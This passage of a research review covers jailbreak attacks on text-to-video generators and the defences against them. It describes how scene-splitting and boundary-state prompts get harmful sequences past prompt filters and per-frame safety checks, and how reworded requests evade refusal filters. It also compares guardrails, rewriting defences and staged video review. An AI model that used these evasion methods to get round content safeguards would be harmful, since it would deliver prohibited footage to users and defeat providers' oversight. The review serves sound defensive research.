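Later attack studies cover some of the newer versions. Chen and colleagues tested Kling 2.1 Master and Hailuo 02, Peng and colleagues tested Veo 3.1, and the TEAR study included Veo 3.1 and Hailuo 2.3. None of these studies lists Kling 3.0, Seedance 2.0 or Google's Gemini Omni models as a target. Lu and colleagues give no version numbers, so their 2026 tests may include newer models than the names suggest.

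Even when a paper gives a version number, it can be unclear which system was tested. Peng and colleagues cite a report on a later system, Kling-Omni, for Kling 1, and a paper about Open-Sora 2.0, an unrelated open-source generator, for Sora 2. These are probably citation errors, but they make it harder to confirm what the team tested. Chen and colleagues also warn that providers can update their models and safety checks without notice, so a success rate can become outdated while the product's name stays the same.

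Success rates measured on older generators don't show whether rates on newer ones would be higher or lower. Better filters would lower the rates, but a generator that follows prompts more faithfully could raise them. In Peng and colleagues' tests, BSB succeeded more often on Veo 3.1 (69.6%) than on the older Kling 1 (64.6%).

### Tests that would isolate a temporal effect

A judge could rate each still alone, without seeing the prompt, which would show whether a video's harm is visible in single frames. The judge could then rate all the stills together, first in order and then in random order, to find out how the sequence matters. The table gives the verdicts of a judge who makes no mistakes and applies a rule only to what a clip shows.

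| Clip and rule | Stills alone | In order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vase smashes on camera; no breaking | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| The vase slowly splits; no breaking | Safe | Unsafe | Safe |
| Someone shakes the vase; no shaking | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| The clip cuts from whole vase to shards; no breaking | Safe | Safe | Safe |

The first two columns separate harm that is visible in a single frame from harm that appears only across the sequence. Shuffling the frames then tests whether their particular order matters or whether the movement breaks the rule in almost any order, as shaking does.

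A real judge would give less clear results. Given shuffled stills of a vase breaking, it might infer their original order, since broken vases don't reassemble, and report a break that the shuffled clip doesn't show. False alarms on single stills would also make some harm that exists only in the sequence appear to be visible in individual frames. People would need to check a sample of the verdicts.

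A fair comparison would also give every method, including the plain prompts, the same number of videos and report the success rate after each attempt. A judge that was not used in the search should decide the final result. Lee and colleagues matched the number of attempts between SceneSplit and RPG-RT and between some versions of SceneSplit, but not between SceneSplit and the plain prompts.

Testing on a generator without filters would show whether an attack changes the footage or only gets past the checks. Lee and colleagues did this with LTX-Video, though they gave SceneSplit more attempts than the plain prompts. TEAR's tests included two open-source generators. Peng and colleagues also ran BSB on the open-source model Wan 2.2 but added safety filters, so this test doesn't serve the same purpose. Chen and colleagues say they evaluated seven generators and list three open-source ones without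 filters, but report results only for the four commercial services.

A low success rate on an unfiltered generator may just mean that the generator can't depict the request. *SafeGen-Bench* addresses this by reporting both a safety score and a quality score, which includes how well the video follows the prompt.

| Control | Which attack studies ran it |
|---|---|
| Verdicts on single stills | Chen and colleagues |
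| Verdicts on several frames together | Lee and colleagues; Peng and colleagues |
| Both kinds of verdict on the same videos | None |
| Shuffled frames | None |
| Equal attempts for all methods, including plain prompts | None clearly; Lee and colleagues did so in part |
| A generator without filters | Lee and colleagues; the TEAR study |
| Results by kind of harm | None |

All of these studies group their results by the benchmark's subdivisions or similar categories, rather than by kind of harm. If a study reported that 90 of 100 successful videos contained a frame that was prohibited on its own, a provider would know to improve its checks of individual frames first. If only ten did, the provider would need a check that compares frames with one another.

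## Checks that judge the whole sequence

A service can look for a harmful sequence in the text of a request or in the finished clip. Checking the text takes little compute and happens before the service generates anything, but the service has to predict what the video will show. Checking the clip lets it examine the actual footage.

### Reading all the scenes together

In a joint check, a language model reads the whole request in order and describes the overall story. The model then applies the content rules to that story. For example, if the request describes a cat beside a vase, then the cat stretching towards it, then a startled cat among shards, the model should infer that the cat breaks the vase.

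In an image-to-video service, the model should assess the supplied picture and the instruction together. *SafeGen-Bench* gives the example of a first frame showing hands next to a knife, which can lead to a cooking video or a self-harm video depending on the text. A filter that checks only the picture cannot distinguish between the two requests.

Reading the whole request works well when the user names what they want. In *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked a model whether to refuse each of 599 requests. It blocked 366 of the 374 unsafe ones and none of the 225 harmless ones. But when the same model reworded the blocked requests in neutral language, 154 of the 366 got past it within eight attempts.

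The filter did much worse on requests that never named the harm. It blocked 22% of the 379 requests that hid an unsafe aim and 21% of 130 harmless requests on risky subjects, so it could barely tell them apart. (The paper gives 21.8% for 509 requests "written with an unsafe intention", but its breakdown shows that the 509 include the 130 harmless ones.) The filter blocked only 8% of the 132 requests labelled "compositional", which presumably combine harmless parts and so come closest to scene splitting.

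T2VShield, the set of defences by Liang and colleagues, rewrites risky prompts instead of refusing them. LLaVA, an open model that reads text and images, analyses the prompt's meaning and possible purpose, lists the risky elements, removes or replaces them, and checks the result. To guide the rewriting, the system retrieves similar harmful examples and their closest harmless counterparts from a pool of 860. It might turn the story of the broken vase into one where the cat sniffs the vase and walks away.

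| Generator | Attack success rate without a defence | With T2VShield |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Sora | 52.9% | 17.2% |
| CogVideoX | 55.6% | 22.4% |
| Pika | 31.3% | 14.7% |
| Luma | 28.7% | 14.2% |
| Kling | 75.5% | 9.1% |

These results also include a check on the finished video, but the rewriting seems to account for most of the drop in the success rate. In a test that added one component at a time, a basic LLaVA rewrite left the rate at 51.1%. Adding step-by-step reasoning about risk lowered it to 44.7%, the retrieved examples then lowered it to 29.7%, and the video check lowered it to 22.4%. Liang and colleagues label this test as Open-Sora, but the last figure matches their result for CogVideoX, so the label may be wrong.

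A check that reads all the scenes together can catch any kind of harm that they reveal as a whole. It can't connect shots that the user requests separately unless the service keeps a history, and it can't predict everything that a generator adds without being asked.

### Inferring the missing event

An accurate summary of a boundary prompt may not mention a break, so the check has to ask what happened in between.

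Zou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TrajShield*, built a defence around this question. A language model separates the fixed parts of the prompt, such as the characters and the setting, from the action. It then writes out the action as a beginning, a middle and an end, filling in whatever the prompt omits. Each stage k gets three risk scores between 0 and 1, and the highest one counts:

r_k = max(content risk, transition risk, prospective risk)

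Content risk concerns the stage on its own. Transition risk concerns the change from the previous stage, so it can be high even if both stages are acceptable, as in the slowly splitting vase. Prospective risk concerns where the action is heading. If r_k exceeds a threshold at any stage, TrajShield rewrites the action from the first stage where this happens and keeps everything before it.

For the boundary prompt, the model might write a middle stage in which the cat knocks the vase to the floor. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the opening scores 0.4 because trouble seems likely, and the fall scores 0.9. TrajShield would keep the cat beside the vase and replace the fall with something harmless.

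On six commercial services, TrajShield lowered the average success rate of 700 plain T2VSafetyBench requests from 70% to 18%. With ordinary rewriting by a language model, the rate was 31% on PixVerse and 52% on Sora 2, compared with 16% and 21% with TrajShield. Inferring the course of events therefore seems to make rewriting more effective. TrajShield also reduced the success rates of SceneSplit and several other attacks to about 6–21%.

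The benefit extended beyond harm that unfolds over time. The rate fell by about 52 percentage points for both the three temporal subdivisions (from 67% to 14%) and the other 11 (from 71% to 19%).

The starting rates are also surprisingly high. Plain requests succeeded 91% of the time on Sora 2, compared with 31% and 33% in the SceneSplit and BSB studies. Human annotators gave nearly the same figure as the automatic judge, so a lenient judge doesn't obviously explain the gap. The teams may have chosen different requests or used the service differently.

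One of the tests with a component removed is also hard to explain, because the incomplete defence did worse than no defence. On Kling, sequential-action requests succeeded 28% of the time with no defence, 12% with TrajShield, and 64% with TrajShield minus its rewriting step. Perhaps that last version passed the written-out action to the generator, including the event that the original prompt had left out, but Zou and colleagues don't say.

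Two of TrajShield's developers, Zonghao Ying and Xiangzheng Zhang, also worked on TFM. TrajShield's main experiments don't include a boundary-state attack, although it seems best suited to stop that kind. BSB might be fairly easy to catch, because its search relies on a language model to predict the missing event. An attacker who knew about the check would look for pairs that mislead the defender's model but not the generator.

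Even a good guess is only a probability. If a generator would show the break in half the clips made from a prompt, rewriting the prompt prevents those clips but needlessly changes the other half.

### Watching the clip in order

A check on the finished clip doesn't have to guess what the video will show, but a model given all the frames may still ignore their order. In *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested X-CLIP, which scores how well a video matches a text. Shuffling the frames of 168 real action clips changed the average score from 0.2429 to 0.2430. A check built on such a model would in practice be as insensitive to order as a check on individual frames.

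They also ran the shuffling test that the attack studies lack. They asked 110 people to rate 64 harmless clips and 61 generated clips that had passed a check of eight still frames but that a video-reading model had rated harmful. Each person saw the material in only one form, and a rating above 50 out of 100 counted as a decision to block.

| What people saw | Suspect clips blocked | Harmless clips blocked |
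|---|---|---|
| The video in order | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| Eight stills | 59.8% | 4.6% |
| The video with its frames shuffled | 16.0% | 4.6% |
| The video in reverse | 12.9% | 5.0% |
| A single frame | 9.8% | 4.6% |

This is good evidence that generators produce harm that appears only in the sequence as a whole, even in response to ordinary benchmark prompts. It also suggests that a sequence check doesn't need every frame, because people who saw only eight frames blocked most of the clips.

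The eight-frame check passed 107 clips that the video-reading model rated harmful. Checking more frames individually could have caught 35 of them, which each contained a frame that the image classifier would have rejected. The other 72 contained no such frame. These counts depend on a threshold that Cao, Guo and colleagues set using only 30 harmless clips.

An order-aware detector distinguished the harmful clips from shuffled copies with an AUC of 0.74, where guessing scores 0.5. Human viewers' ratings reached 0.84. When the researchers searched for clips that stayed harmful after shuffling, the detector's AUC fell to 0.52. However, harm that survives shuffling tends to be visible in individual frames, so a frame check became more useful. Together, the two checks held the attacker's success rate to about 30%.

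The 0.74 figure is for telling harmful clips from scrambled copies, so it doesn't show how well the detector would work in a real service, which has to tell harmful clips from ordinary videos. The study doesn't measure how many ordinary videos the detector would block. The detector also relies on the same model that labelled the clips as harmful.

Sound can convey an event that the pictures don't show. If a clip shows a cat beside a vase, cuts to an empty hallway as pottery crashes off-screen, and returns to a floor covered in shards, few viewers will doubt what happened. A check that analyses only the images would have to infer the break. T2VShield doesn't analyse sound. OpenAI's checks for Sora 2 included audio transcripts, but a transcript of speech might leave out a crash.

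### Guardrails built for video

A video guardrail is a model trained to apply content rules to video. Chen, Pinto and colleagues (2024) trained an early example, *SafeWatch*, on what they describe as two million real and generated videos. It takes a video and a written policy and returns a description, a verdict on each rule and an explanation. They report that it outperformed earlier guardrails by 28.2% on their own benchmark.

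To reduce computation, SafeWatch first divides a video into events and usually passes one frame from each to the model. The model can compare the whole vase with the shards if they count as separate events. But if the slow split counts as one event, the model receives only a single frame, which can't show the vase breaking.

T2VShield's video check examines the whole video, clips of about 15 frames, and clips of about five. An image classifier checks the frames, and another model describes each segment in words for a text classifier to judge. A description such as "a vase cracks and falls apart" could expose the slow split. The system blocks the video if any segment fails, so an error on any one of them can block a harmless video. The main results cover the quality of videos made from 300 harmless prompts, but not how many of those videos the check would block.

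Liang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o as a video check, using one frame per second. It lowered the attack success rate on CogVideoX only from 55.6% to 47.2%. This is puzzling because they also used GPT-4o to determine which attacks had succeeded. A check that used the same model and a similar procedure should have blocked almost every video counted as a success.

*SafeLens* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) compared several guardrails and general models on AI-generated videos from the SafeWatch collection. Each model had to label each video as safe or as one of six kinds of violation. The last column shows the share of safe videos that each model labeled as a violation.

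| Model | Average accuracy over seven classes | False alarms on safe videos |
|---|---|---|
| SafeLens | 76.7% | 20.5% |
| SafeLens, fast stage only | 73.1% | 12.4% |
| OmniGuard-3B, with extra training | 67.7% | 64.8% |
| SafeWatch-8B | 59.5% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 9.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.9% | 11.5% |
| OmniGuard-7B | 47.5% | 14.7% |

SafeLens had the highest average accuracy but more than twice as many false alarms as SafeWatch. The retrained OmniGuard ranks third in this table but would flag nearly two-thirds of safe videos. Average accuracy understates this problem because safe videos are only one of the seven classes, whereas they would probably be the great majority in a real service.

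SafeLens reads at most one frame per second, so it receives about five frames from a five-second clip. The comparison doesn't include shuffled videos, so it can't show whether any of these models used the order of events.

### Which attacks the tests cover

SafeWatch appeared before any of the scene-splitting and boundary-state attacks. For the newer systems, the table summarises the main published experiments.

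| System | Tested on scene splitting | Tested on boundary states | Did the attacker adapt to the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2VShield | No | No | No |
| TrajShield | Yes | No | No |
| SafeLens | No | No | No |
| Order-aware detector | Only as a source of clips | No | Yes |
| Staged review of live video | No, but it includes "compositional" requests | No | In part, through retries and reworded prompts |

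In the paper on the order-aware detector, scene splitting did little better than plain prompts. Within four attempts, it produced a harmful clip that passed the eight-frame check for 16.3% of requests, compared with 13.8% for plain prompts. The paper doesn't separately report how well the order-aware detector handled those clips.

Testing a defence against a fixed attack can make it look more effective than it is, because attackers can revise their prompts after a failure, as SceneSplit and BSB do. Running either method from the start against a service protected by TrajShield would be a harder test than replaying prompts developed without it.

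### What providers disclose

Developers' documentation contains little about sequence checks. *SANA-Streaming* (2026), which presents a model for editing video in real time, recommends policy checks before generation, during it when needed, and before the service returns the video. For the finished video, it suggests running a safety classifier on frames sampled from the beginning, middle and end, and blocking the video or sending it to a person if any frame fails. This still judges each frame separately, so a clip of the slow split would pass.

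OpenAI's and Google's documents don't settle whether either company has used a sequence check.

### Legitimate films with the same events

A crime drama, a news report and a safety course can all contain the sequence that a check is designed to detect. For example, a museum might want a video that shows new staff how visitors knock vases over. If the rule bans showing a break, the check would correctly flag the video, and the provider would need an exception for training material. But whether the exception applies depends on who will use the video and why, which the frames don't show.

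Guessing the user's intention from the prompt is especially risky. In the streaming study, the prompt filter blocked about a fifth of harmless requests on risky subjects. Of all the harmless requests on these subjects, 24% led to footage automatically labeled as harmful, compared with 3% of everyday requests. Innocent users can therefore receive prohibited videos, and some suspicious requests produce nothing wrong. This is a reason to let doubtful prompts through and judge the footage instead. A rule limited to what the footage shows would also allow dramas that cut away from a prohibited event.

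False alarms are a serious problem even for a fairly accurate check, because most videos are harmless. Suppose 1% of 100,000 videos break a rule and the check catches 80% of them. With SafeWatch's 9.2% false-alarm rate, it would block 800 prohibited videos and 9,108 harmless ones. At a 0.4% rate, it would block 396 harmless videos.

The 9.2% figure may overstate the rate in everyday use, because the SafeWatch collection includes harmless videos within its unsafe categories, and these are probably harder to judge than a typical request. In the streaming study, where the harmless prompts were more ordinary, the video-reading model wrongly stopped 1.8% of harmless clips when it checked everything and 0.4% when it checked only suspicious parts. But these rates represent only four clips and one clip out of 225.

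### Cheap checks first, closer review second

The time needed to judge a whole clip varies widely. T2VShield takes about 17 seconds per video on a high-end graphics processor. In the streaming study, a video-reading model took 1.85 seconds to check all of a five-second clip that took 13.1 seconds to generate. The model was also faster than the frame-by-frame detectors, taking 0.32 seconds per segment compared with 2.46.

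An operator can lower the cost by running a cheap check on everything and a slower one only where needed. If the cheap check costs c_1, the close review costs c_2, and a share q of videos needs the review, then

average cost per video = c_1 + q × c_2

SafeLens checks videos in up to two stages. A small classifier takes about 0.04 seconds and makes the decision if it is at least 90% confident. Otherwise, a larger model reads descriptions of the frames and reasons about the rules, which takes about five seconds. The average of 1.76 seconds per video implies that roughly a third of the videos went to the slower stage. If the classifier is confident but wrong, the larger model does not review its decision.

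Cao, Ding and colleagues built a two-stage system for live video, which the generator releases in segments of about 12 frames. A small network reads the generator's internal values and gives each segment a suspicion score. If the score is high enough, a video-reading model examines the segment, and only that model can stop the clip. For each 81-frame clip, they measured how many harmful frames reached the viewer.

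| Method | Harmful frames shown per unsafe clip | Frames reviewed per harmless clip |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 46.25 | 0 |
| Image classifier on every frame | 9.36 | 80.3 |
| Close review of random segments | 37.20 | 4.8 |
| Close review of suspicious segments | 2.35 | 5.3 |
| Close review of every segment | 0.91 | 80.1 |

Reviewing only suspicious segments gave most of the protection of reviewing everything, while the reviewer examined about a fifteenth as many harmless frames. The video-reading model that reviewed the segments also helped label which frames were harmful, which could bias the results in its favour. But the ranking of the methods stayed the same when SafeWatch supplied the labels, and a smaller check against human judgments also supported it.

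The approach was weaker on the cases closest to temporal decomposition. For the "compositional" requests, it reduced the average number of harmful frames only from 5.94 to 4.13. When users switched to an unsafe request partway through a clip, it reduced the number from 10.93 to 6.63, whereas reviewing every segment left 1.48. Retrying the same prompt also raised attackers' total number of harmful frames from 2.53 to 8.28.

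The reviewer also checks less than a second of video at a time. If the vase is whole in one segment and in shards several segments later, no single review covers both. A service that returns finished files can avoid this by reviewing the entire clip before delivering it.

Such a service could have a small language model read each request as a single story and guess any missing event, while an ordinary frame check examines every video. If a story seemed suspicious, the service would still generate the video, but a video-reading model would then review the full clip in order, along with its sound and the original request, and pass any case it couldn't settle to a person. The operator could also consider the user's earlier requests, or change the generator so it no longer produces certain content.

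The operator should also send a random sample of unflagged videos to close review, to find out what the lightweight checks miss. Those checks don't have to account for the order of frames. In the streaming tests, a version of the small network that ignored order worked about as well, because the reviewer could judge the sequence. But the lightweight checks do have to flag any request or scene that deserves attention. If only a frame check were used to select videos for review, the slowly splitting vase would never reach the reviewer.
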